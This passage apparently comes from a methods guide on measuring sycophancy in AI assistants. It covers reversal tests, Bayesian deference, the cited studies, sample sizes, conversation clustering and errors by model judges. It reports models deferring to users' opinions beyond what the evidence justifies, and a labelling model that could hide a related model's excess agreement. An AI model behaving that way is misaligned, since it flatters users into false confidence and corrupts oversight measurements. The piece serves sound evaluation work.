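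Without any influence, each of the 36 changed answers is therefore equally likely to fall in the first row or the second, like a coin toss. The one-sided probability of 30 or more in the first row is

P = [C(36, 30) + C(36, 31) + … + C(36, 36)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 29,000. Statisticians know this calculation as the exact version of McNemar's test.

The assistant agreed in 224 of the 400 conversations (two for each question in the first row and one for each of the 164), or 56%. That is six points above the expected rate, which is exactly 50% because the tester made the users take each side equally often. A binomial test that treated the 400 conversations as independent would give a p-value of about 0.9%, which is much weaker evidence than the paired test gives. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores the questions on which the assistant gave the same answer both times.

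Under the kappa formula, an excess of six points implies that (0.56 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 12%, of answers simply repeat the user's view. With real users whose views an honest assistant would endorse 75% of the time, the same habit would produce an excess of only three points.

The tester must reverse the user's opinion but keep the question the same, because some assistants may tend to say yes to any question. If the tester asks "Is this clause enforceable?" and then "Is this clause unenforceable?", with a user who hopes for a yes each time, such an assistant will seem to agree with both users. If the question stays the same, the assistant says yes both times and falls in the third row, where its answers don't distort the result.

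An assistant can pass the test if opposite tendencies cancel out. For example, it might give in to users on medical questions and contradict them on political ones, with 18 questions in each of the first two rows. The tester can check for this by asking each question twice with the same opinion and counting how many answers change. If five of 200 answers change when the user repeats an opinion and 36 change when the user reverses it, the opinion affects the answers even if the overall excess is zero.

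### Giving in, or just changing the answer

Some sycophancy tests challenge the assistant's answer. If the assistant then changes it, it may have deferred to the user, or it may have been unsure enough to change its answer anyway. One control is a challenge that doesn't tell the assistant what the user believes, such as "Are you sure?"

Chen and colleagues found that a user's stated opinion and the question "Are you sure?" act through different attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one part of the text to another. They copied the output of individual heads from a neutral run into a run with a wrong opinion to see which heads restored the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small group of early heads carried the user's opinion, and switching them off removed most of the sycophantic agreement with little loss of accuracy. Mostly the same heads were involved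 when the user stated the opinion after the model's first answer, or described the preferred option without naming it. After "Are you sure?", a different group of heads suppressed the original correct answer and promoted another.

The result comes from three small open models released in 2024, and in two of them the opinion was spread over more attention heads. The result may not hold for current assistants, but it is a reason to treat "Are you sure?" and "I think the answer is no" as different kinds of challenge, rather than the first as a weaker form of the second.

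For example, a tester might take 100 yes/no questions and compare three follow-ups. Four answers change when the question is simply repeated, 12 change after "Are you sure?", and 30 change after the user states the opposite view. The four changes measure instability. The 12 include both instability and a reaction to doubt, because "Are you sure?" hints that something is wrong. Reporting all three rates is safer than subtracting 12 from 30 and attributing the other 18 changes to the stated view, because if different mechanisms are at work, some of the 12 answers may not be among the 30.

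### How much friction is normal

People who work well together sometimes disagree, so a record of conversations with no friction might look suspicious. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a possible baseline in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They studied 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026, using a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to the researchers, and found friction in 49.7%.

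That figure measures friction rather than disagreement. Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that slows the user's progress, including vague requests and files the model cannot open. The model's limitations or errors alone caused 38.6% of the cases, and the user alone caused 19.4%. In the remaining 42%, an underspecified request led the model to misread what the user wanted. An assistant could cause plenty of friction while agreeing with every opinion its users express, and a polite correction might slow nobody down and so not be counted.

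The data on repair are slightly more relevant. In 49.7% of the conversations with friction, or about a quarter of all conversations, the user tried to fix the problem directly, for instance by correcting the model or supplying what was missing. When users challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations ended productively, and when they corrected a factual error, 76.8% did. These figures suggest that disagreement is often useful. But a language model judged which outcomes were productive, and a conversation could also seem to have ended well because the assistant gave in to a mistaken challenge.

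In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) examined whether good and bad sessions differ in friction, meaning deliberate slowdowns such as a probing question or a stated assumption. They scored each session by the quality of the result minus the effort it took, then compared the top quarter (productive) with the bottom quarter (unproductive), with 59 sessions in each. Productive sessions had 0.77 moments of friction per turn and unproductive ones had 0.79, which was not a significant difference. The totals per session did differ, at 8.0 and 14.1, because the unproductive sessions were longer. This difference in length is partly built into the scores, which penalise long exchanges.

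The AI and its users divided the work differently in productive and unproductive sessions. The AI spent 44% of its turns on probing questions in productive sessions and 27% in unproductive ones. Users repaired misunderstandings almost four times as often in the unproductive sessions. They agreed with the AI about three times as often in the productive sessions, so frequent agreement can be a sign that the work is going well.

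Neither study gives a rate of friction below which a tester should suspect sycophancy. A sudden drop in friction for the same assistant, with similar users and tasks, might be worth investigating, but it could also mean that the assistant has become better at understanding requests.

### Choosing a comparison

The table sets out what each comparison requires and what it can miss.

| Comparison | Main assumption | Cost | Blind spot |
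|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | The people chosen respond as an honest assistant should | Human answers to the same questions, and a way to classify all the answers | Flattery that people also engage in |
| Neutral prompts | The opinion can come out without changing the question | One extra answer per question | Flattery that does not depend on a stated opinion |
| Reversed opinions | The two prompts differ only in the opinion | Two answers per question, and control over the prompts | Flattery that does not depend on a stated opinion, and opposite effects that cancel out |
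| Repetition and "Are you sure?" | The follow-up gives no information about the right answer | One or two extra answers per question | Sycophancy in the first answer |
| Friction rates | Friction reflects disagreement, and the users and tasks are similar | Access to many conversations | Whether the assistant should have disagreed |

The reversal test is the best of these for factual questions and for opinions that a user could plausibly hold either way, because its expected agreement rate follows from the design. It works less well for personal advice. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user's stated opinion but is still flattering. An assistant that reassured everyone this way would give the same answer whether users thought they were right or wrong, so it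 would pass the reversal test, and only the comparison with people would reveal the problem.

The reversal test can also flag an assistant for treating a user's opinion as evidence. If an assistant is unsure whether two drugs are safe to take together, it should lean somewhat more towards yes when a pharmacist says they are, and towards no when the pharmacist says they aren't. On some questions, it would then agree both times without flattering anyone. The test measures the total influence of the user's opinion, and a tester needs another method, such as the Bayesian framework BASIL, to work out how much of that influence is justified.

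## How far a user's opinion should move the assistant

Justified deference is how much an assistant should change its answer when it treats a user's opinion as evidence. A tester can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they know how sure the assistant was before hearing the opinion and how often such users are right.

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that the answer to a yes/no question is yes, and a user who is right 70% of the time on such questions says no. The user would say no 30% of the time if the answer were yes, and 70% of the time if it were no. The assistant's confidence in yes should therefore fall to

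(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%

It should be less sure but keep its answer. If it had started at 60%, its confidence should fall to

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.46, or about 39%

and it should switch to no. On a yes/no question, the assistant should switch whenever its own confidence is lower than the user's accuracy.

This calculation assumes that the user's errors are independent of the assistant's. A user who repeats another AI's answer adds less information, and a user who states the same opinion three times adds nothing after the first.

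### The effect on the expected agreement rate

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure on half of the questions and 60% sure on the other half, and is right that often. Users are right 70% of the time on each half.

| Questions | Agreement if the assistant ignores users | Agreement with justified deference | Accuracy if it ignores users | Accuracy with justified deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure | 66% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
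| 60% sure | 54% | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| All | 60% | 83% | 75% | 80% |

Justified deference makes the assistant five percentage points more accurate and raises its agreement rate by 23 points. A tester who ignores this deference would expect 60% agreement. With twenty exchanges and a 5% cutoff, the tester would flag any assistant that agreed at least 17 times. If ten of the exchanges come from each half, the tester would flag the reasonable assistant 54% of the time.

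A test can avoid these false alarms by using only questions on which the assistant's confidence in its answer is higher than users' accuracy. A user's opinion should never change the answer to those questions, so the expected rate needs no adjustment.

### How far models move

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran an experiment much like the worked example. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told them another language model's answer and how accurate that model was. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could set its answer and accuracy freely. They measured confidence from the probabilities that the model being tested assigned to the two options.

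The table shows the confidence below which Google's Gemma 3 12B usually switched when the adviser disagreed.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayes' rule: switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When Gemma was 90% confident in an answer, it usually switched if an adviser who was right 70% of the time disagreed, although its confidence should have fallen only to 79%. At 75% confidence, it tended to switch even when the adviser was no better than chance. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

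Those figures come from trials in which Gemma could not see its first answer. When it could see that answer, it switched in 39% of the trials with opposing advice, rather than 85%. An assistant in a chat can normally see its earlier answers, so it may resist a challenge to them more than an opinion in the user's first message. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. Both models are now old. The advice supposedly came from an AI, so the overreaction can be explained without a wish to please the user.

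### Comparing the user with a stranger

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the shift occurs because the opinion is the user's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, given some evidence, in three versions of the same prompt. The first contained no opinion, the second added that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third replaced the name with "I". If a model treats opinions only as evidence, the named person's opinion should change its estimate about as much as the user's.

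The descriptive measure is the extra shift, in log-odds:

log( p_user / (1 − p_user) ) − log( p_third / (1 − p_third) )

where p_user and p_third are the probabilities the model gives after the user's opinion and after the third party's.

The normative measure tests whether opinions make the model's probabilities less consistent. The model also outputs its probability for the outcome before the evidence, and its probabilities for the evidence with and without the outcome. Bayes' rule uses these to calculate what the model's answer should be. The measure is how much the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the model's answer and this target changes when the prompt includes an opinion. Neither measure requires known correct answers, so both work on matters of judgment.

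Atwell and colleagues gave models three tasks: predicting how an unfinished conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country. The table shows the average shift towards the stated opinion when they asked each model once for a percentage.

| Model | From no opinion to the user's | From no opinion to a third party's | From a third party's to the user's |
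|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.16 | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.55 | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

A shift of 0.62 would take a probability from 50% to 65%, and a shift of 0.08 would take it to 52%. The extra shift when the opinion was the user's was statistically significant for all six models. GPT-4o mini moved more than twice as far in total as Claude Haiku 4.5, but nearly all of that difference also appeared in the control, where the opinion was a stranger's.

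A stranger's opinion is an imperfect baseline, though. The shift it causes may itself be too large, as with Gemma and the coin-toss adviser. Atwell and colleagues also suspect that mentioning a stranger's opinion hints at the user's own. But a user may know more about the situation than a stranger does, which would justify some extra shift.

On the normative measure, the user's opinion increased the error when the model had already moved too far on the evidence, and usually reduced it when the model had not moved far enough. For Mistral 7B, the error rose by 0.08 in the first case and fell by 0.36 in the second. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvements as being right for the wrong reason. Claude Haiku 4.5's error hardly changed overall (+0.004), but a small average change can combine two opposite effects. The target also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, so if an assistant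 correctly lowered its estimate from 90% to 79% after hearing the user, the fall would count as an 11-point error.

Atwell and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent estimates. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The training mostly removed the difference between the user and a third party, but opinions in general still had a large influence.

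### Predictable changes of mind

Another check on rational updating doesn't require the tester to know how reliable the evidence is. If a reasoner is 70% sure of a claim and expects further thought to leave it 80% sure on average, it should already be 80% sure. A rational reasoner's expected later belief therefore equals its current belief:

E[later belief | current belief = p] = p

Mathematicians call this the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it by fitting a line to a model's changes of belief:

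later belief − starting belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero for a rational reasoner. If it is 0.1, the average change in belief is five percentage points higher for claims that start at 80% than for claims that start at 30%. He et al. call a positive slope "entrenchment" because the model tends to move further towards whatever it already believed.

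The experiments covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.10 on the Reddit debates, 0.09 on the papers and 0.04 on the forecasts. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, only 6 of 18 slopes were positive.

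On forecasting questions, larger slopes were associated with less accurate predictions, which supports treating them as a sign of faulty reasoning. But a positive slope can also arise without faulty reasoning if the model's starting beliefs are too cautious. For example, if claims that it rates at 70% are true 90% of the time, good evidence will on average raise its belief. Random errors in measuring the starting belief lower the slope, so a score of zero does not rule out entrenchment.

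He et al. suggest extending the method to sycophancy but did not do so. A tester could try to predict changes in the assistant's belief from the user's stance instead of from the starting belief, coding the stance as +1 for a user who supports the claim and −1 for one who opposes it. The first change after the user states a view may be justified deference. The assistant has then taken that view into account, so the stance should not predict any further change. Suppose an assistant moves from 40% to 60% when a user supports a claim, and then to 75% as the user repeats it. The move to 60% could be reasonable, but further moves like the one to 75% could not be if they consistently followed the user's stance.

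Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how well the user's stance predicts the assistant's, comparing separate replies rather than stages of one conversation. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, with the imagined user ranging from sceptical to convinced. Judge models estimated the probability expressed in each prompt (v) and in each reply (c). For each claim, the researchers then fitted

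log( c / (1 − c) ) = α + β × log( v / (1 − v) ) + error

The Pander Score is the average slope β, multiplied by 100. In August 2026 it was 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, 16 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1 for Claude Fable 5. If a model with a score of 28 answers 50% to a neutral user, it would answer about 65% to a user who sounds 90% sure.

Whether a score of 28 is too high depends on what the users know. If a user's confidence reflected reliable, independent evidence, then under Bayes' rule the assistant should add that evidence in full to its own, and the right score would be 100. Botas and colleagues chose claims where users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and removed prompts containing new evidence, so the right score should be near zero.

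Scores were higher when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, such as writing a sign that repeats an exaggerated health statistic. Claude Fable 5 rose to 19 and GLM-5.2 to 70. The ranking of models was fairly stable, but their scores depended on which AI had written the prompts. On conversational prompts, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher with one prompt writer than with the other.

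### Sycophancy and stubbornness

Botas and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant would get a perfect Pander Score if it never changed its mind. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that this problem is general, because giving in to users is part of a broader and mostly useful tendency to revise answers when given new information.

In one study, four models answered multiple-choice questions that they could get right, with an added sentence endorsing a tempting wrong answer. The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools much more often than users, and followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. The user still had slightly more influence than an ordinary third party, as in BASIL.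 Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, which is evidence against simple approval-seeking.

Shapira and colleagues then included questions that the models had first got wrong, and suggested the correct answer. Across both kinds of question, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also distinguished less between a user's guess and a credible source. Telling models to resist users' opinions also made them follow credible sources less, and the two reductions were closely correlated.

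The link also appears inside two small open models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output. Shapira and colleagues took the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models then gave in to users less, but also accepted fewer valid corrections from reliable sources. A separate search for the weights that support following reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000, whereas repeating the original search with different examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the two behaviours share only some of their weights.

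*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) also finds that methods for reducing one behaviour often reduce the other. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that short answers may partly cause this. When models can finish reasoning, the two behaviours separate, and models correct mistakes after a challenge more often than they abandon right answers. Shapira and colleagues asked only for the letter of the chosen option, so their results may overstate how closely the behaviours are tied in ordinary conversation.

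A tester can measure both sycophancy and stubbornness by showing the model one answer from a user and a different answer from a reliable document. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) uses this design. A model that follows the user is sycophantic, one that keeps its original answer is stubborn, and one that adopts the document's answer has updated correctly.

These tests use clear cases, in which a claim has either no support or strong support. Shapira and colleagues caution that the normative boundary "remains open" for cases in between, such as a user who sounds confident or claims expertise. Bayes' rule would determine how far the assistant should move if the tester knew how informative the user's opinion was, but usually nobody does. Small errors in estimating this can greatly change the expected agreement rate. In the example with two halves, raising users' accuracy from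 59% to 61% raises the expected rate from about 55% to 79%, because the assistant should then defer on every question where it is only 60% sure. Real confidence levels vary more smoothly, but testers should still report the expected rate for a range of plausible user accuracies.

### When users treat an echo as evidence

Users also have to decide how much an assistant's reply should change their opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show what happens when a rational user mistakes a reply that echoes their own opinion for independent evidence.

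In their model, p(h) is the user's belief in a hypothesis h. The user states one hypothesis, h*, chosen with a probability equal to the user's belief in it. A sycophantic chatbot then produces data d that would be typical if h* were true, with probability p(d | h*). The user thinks the data come from the real world and applies Bayes' rule. Averaged over what the user might state and what the chatbot might reply, the new belief in h is

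Σ_d [ p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′) ] × [ Σ_h* p(d | h*) p(h*) ] = Σ_d p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The second bracket is the overall probability of the reply d. It equals the denominator in the first bracket, so the two cancel. On average, the user's belief does not change, and the conversation brings users no closer to the truth.

Individual users nevertheless become more confident. Suppose 1,000 people are undecided about a claim. Half tell the chatbot it is true, and half tell it the claim is false. Each reply contains a fact that seems 1.5 times as likely if the user's view is correct as it would be if the view were wrong. After ten replies, every user is about 98% sure of their view, and half of them are wrong. The average belief in the claim is still 50%. As with the assistant that agreed with twenty views in a row, the support carries almost no information because the user would have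 received it either way.

Knowing about sycophancy only partly protects users. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated rational users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, these users still became 99% sure of a false claim more often than users of an impartial chatbot did. Heavier sycophancy was less dangerous because users could detect it. A chatbot limited to true statements could still mislead them by choosing which truths to mention.

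Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. The first set was 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another set from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. The table shows how the chatbot's instructions affected the results.

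| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sets that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sets that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A typical participant might guess "numbers that increase by two". The confirming chatbot would answer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the confirming one. Random examples helped people find the rule about five times as often. However, 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the confirming group. The difference in how often people found the rule with confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant.

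A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent. In that group, 11.8% of people found the rule, twice the share among those who used the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than praise.

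## How many exchanges a test needs

A test with twenty exchanges will catch an assistant that agrees with everyone, but it will usually miss a milder bias. In the running example, where half the questions are easy and half are hard, an honest assistant agrees with its users 72% of the time. With twenty exchanges and a 5% cutoff, the test flags only assistants that agree 19 or 20 times. If an assistant agrees 82% of the time, ten percentage points more than an honest one, the test catches it only 10% of the time.

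### The sample-size formula

To plan a larger test, the tester first chooses the smallest excess worth detecting. If p₀ is the expected agreement rate and p₁ is the rate the test should detect, the number of independent exchanges needed is

n = [ ( z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here z_α depends on the false alarm rate and z_β on the power. For a one-sided false alarm rate of 5%, where only too much agreement counts against the assistant, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, z_β is 0.842. Detecting a rate of 82% against a baseline of 72% therefore takes

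[ (1.645 × 0.449 + 0.842 × 0.384) / 0.10 ]² ≈ 113 exchanges

Detecting an agreement rate of 77% takes about 478 exchanges, because halving the excess agreement roughly quadruples the sample required. Detecting a rate of 92% takes only about 24 exchanges.

The formula uses a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on the CLT with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 113 exchanges, the exact binomial test flags an assistant that agrees at least 90 times. The test's false alarm rate is about 4% and its power is about 78%, so the formula is accurate enough for planning, but the test itself should use the exact calculation.

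### High baselines

At a baseline agreement rate of 72%, ten agreements in a row are significant at the 5% cutoff, because the probability of that streak is 0.72¹⁰, or 3.7%. At a baseline of 93% it takes 42 in a row, and at 99% it takes 299.

Scores near the maximum cause the same difficulty in other evaluations. In *mimeo*, Kassis (2026) tested whether giving an AI agent a file about a named expert improved its engineering work. The agent already found 95% to 97% of the planted problems without the file, which left almost no room for improvement. Kassis treats the question as unresolved.

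A tester learns more from each exchange by choosing questions that users often get wrong. Suppose an assistant repeats the user's view in 36% of exchanges and answers honestly in the rest. The table shows how many exchanges the formula requires to detect this habit.

| Exchanges tested | Honest agreement | Agreement with the habit | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions users nearly always get right | 93% | 95.5% | 565 |
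| All questions in the running example | 72% | 82% | 113 |
| The hard half | 44% | 64% | 38 |
| The hard half, only where the user is wrong | 20% | 49% | 15 |

The exact test needs 17 exchanges in the last case rather than 15. In the running example, 30% of all exchanges involve a user who is wrong on a hard question, so a tester would find 17 such cases among about 57 ordinary exchanges, though somebody has to check which users are wrong.

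Selecting these cases makes the test less realistic. The excess is 29 points among them and ten points across all exchanges, so a tester who reports only the larger figure will exaggerate how often ordinary users meet the problem. Invented users could also give a misleading rate if they are more or less emotional than real ones. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models eight versions of the same prompts, including posts by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models often became more sycophantic when the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress.

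One compromise is to sample real exchanges, take more of them from difficult topics, and then weight each topic by its share of ordinary use.

### Exchanges in the same conversation

The figure of 113 assumes independent exchanges. Exchanges in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history, so their outcomes tend to be alike. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. The groups here are conversations. With m exchanges in each, the design effect is

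1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is the factor by which grouping exchanges into conversations increases the variance of the estimated agreement rate, and therefore the number of exchanges needed. With ten exchanges per conversation and a correlation of 0.2 between exchanges in the same conversation, the design effect is 2.8, so the test needs about 316 exchanges, or 32 conversations, instead of 113 exchanges. If the tester treats these 316 exchanges as independent, the test will flag about 16% of honest assistants instead of 5%.

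At a correlation of 0.2, a conversation of any length counts as at most 1/0.2, or five, independent exchanges. The test needs 113 independent exchanges, so it needs at least 23 conversations. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's judgments of AI answers. If all the exchanges came from one group with a correlation of just 0.01, they would count as at most 100 independent ones, too few for the test. Taking a single exchange from each of 113 conversations avoids the problem.

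The strength of the correlation depends on the data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured 0.74 for maths problems built from the same template and 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, reports 0.258 for answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, its 2,400 responses carry about as much information as 407 independent ones. The table applies these values to the running example.

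| Correlation | Design effect with ten exchanges per conversation | Exchanges needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 113 |
| 0.037 | 1.3 | 151 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 316 |
| 0.258 | 3.3 | 375 |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 866 |

None of these correlations concerns agreement within a conversation. The closest evidence is in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026), which examines 202 conversations between people and AI systems. For three labels of manipulative behaviour, the median correlation between consecutive turns ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. Schessl found 65 associations that looked significant when every turn counted as independent, but 30 of them were no longer significant in an analysis that resampled whole conversations. The conversations came from only four users, one of whom supplied 79% of the data, so the share of associations that lose significance may differ elsewhere.

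A tester can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. Qiu's pilots predicted the loss of precision to within a few percent in typical cases, provided the calculation reflected how the problems were sampled. When 100 maths problems came from only ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95% because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ.

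*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that dividing the sample size by the design effect is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model as the stricter method. In a test of agreement, this model would give each conversation its own agreement rate, drawn from a common distribution.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of groups and using standard errors that account for the grouping. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the ordinary one, which corresponds to a design effect of about nine. Miller also shows that repeating questions is a poor substitute for asking new ones. In an example where difficulty is spread evenly, unlimited repetition improves precision no more than tripling the number of questions would.

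In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asks evaluators to state whether a result covers only the questions tested or all similar questions. A claim about all similar questions needs a wider interval. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance from nine countries and the European Union in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance recommends power analysis and statistically robust baselines, but it excludes evaluations of how a model tends to behave, which would include tests for excess agreement.

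### Labelling errors

People can't read thousands of exchanges, so testers usually have a language model label them. Its sensitivity is the share of real agreements that it labels as agreement, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it labels correctly. If θ is the true agreement rate, the labelled rate is

θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

When agreement is measured with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a true rate of 72% appears as 71.2%, and 82% appears as 79.7%. The ten-point excess shrinks to 8.5 points, so detecting it takes about 163 independent exchanges instead of 113.

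The same labeller must process the baseline answers, or the tester must correct for the labeller's errors. Without either step, an honest assistant can look sycophantic. In the test restricted to users who are wrong, an honest assistant agrees 20% of the time, but the labeller would mark 27% of its answers as agreement.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the formula above for the true rate:

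θ = (labelled rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a labelled rate of 79.7%, this gives (0.797 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 82%.

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose there are 1,000 independent exchanges, and people have labelled 100 real agreements and 100 other answers. The 95% interval for the agreement rate would be about ±2.9 points if sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, but is ±5.2 points when they are estimated. With unlimited exchanges and the same 200 human labels, it would still be ±4.3 points. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the human labels. Here it would assign about 147 of the 200 to real agreements, reducing the ±4.3 to ±3.8.

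Correcting an agreement rate for labelling errors requires the rate of each kind of error, not just overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues checked 500 labels from a GPT-4 judge against human labels and found 86.4% agreement. If a labeller is wrong 13.6% of the time and the true agreement rate is 82%, the labelled rate could be anywhere from 68% to 96%, depending on which kind of error the labeller makes. The sample of human labels must also be large enough to estimate these error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three examples for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

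Asking the same model to label each answer several times adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated labels on one benchmark, so ten labels provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### A labeller that shares the assistant's leanings

The correction fails if the labeller's error rates differ for the assistant being tested. A labeller related to the assistant might, for example, label its soft endorsements as neutral. Suppose the labeller's sensitivity is 95% on the answers used for calibration but 85% on this assistant's answers. A true agreement rate of 82% would then appear as 71.5%, and the correction would raise it only to 72.4%, hiding nearly all of the ten-point excess.

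Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example of a judge whose error rates differ between the models it grades. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. The judge graded Gemma's answers much less reliably than Qwen's, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval was entirely below zero, so the wrong conclusion looked statistically significant. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when they differ.

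*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* includes a simple check for favouritism by its judge, which came from the same company as one of the four models under test. The judge's net error was almost the same for that model (−0.041) as for the others (−0.039). However, the people who supplied the correct labels could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to repeat its mistakes. People who label calibration data should work without seeing the model's labels.

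Human labels can also reveal kinds of agreement that models tend to miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. A model labeller may similarly detect "you're right" but miss an answer that leaves out the main objection to the user's plan.

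### An uncertain baseline

The formula treats the expected agreement rate as known. If the tester estimates it from a sample of neutral or human answers, chance affects that sample too. Miller gives the standard error of a difference between two independent rates as

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two rates. With samples of equal size, detecting 82% against 72% takes about 218 exchanges and 218 baseline answers. Comparing answers to the same questions usually reduces this, because some of the variation affects both answers and cancels out. The reversal test goes further, since its design fixes the expected rate at 50%.

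If honest assistants actually agree 75% of the time but the tester assumes 72%, a test with 113 exchanges flags about 15% of honest assistants, and a test with 478 exchanges flags about 42%.

Testing against the highest plausible baseline is safer. If the honest rate could be as high as 75%, detecting an assistant that agrees 82% of the time takes about 219 independent exchanges. Testing against the agreement ceiling of 80% takes about 2,400. With a gap that small, better information about the honest rate would probably help more than additional exchanges.

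### Testing many users, topics or models

Cutoffs need to be stricter when researchers test several topics, groups of users or assistants, or test the same assistant repeatedly over time. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which is used to compare models, includes two standard corrections, Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

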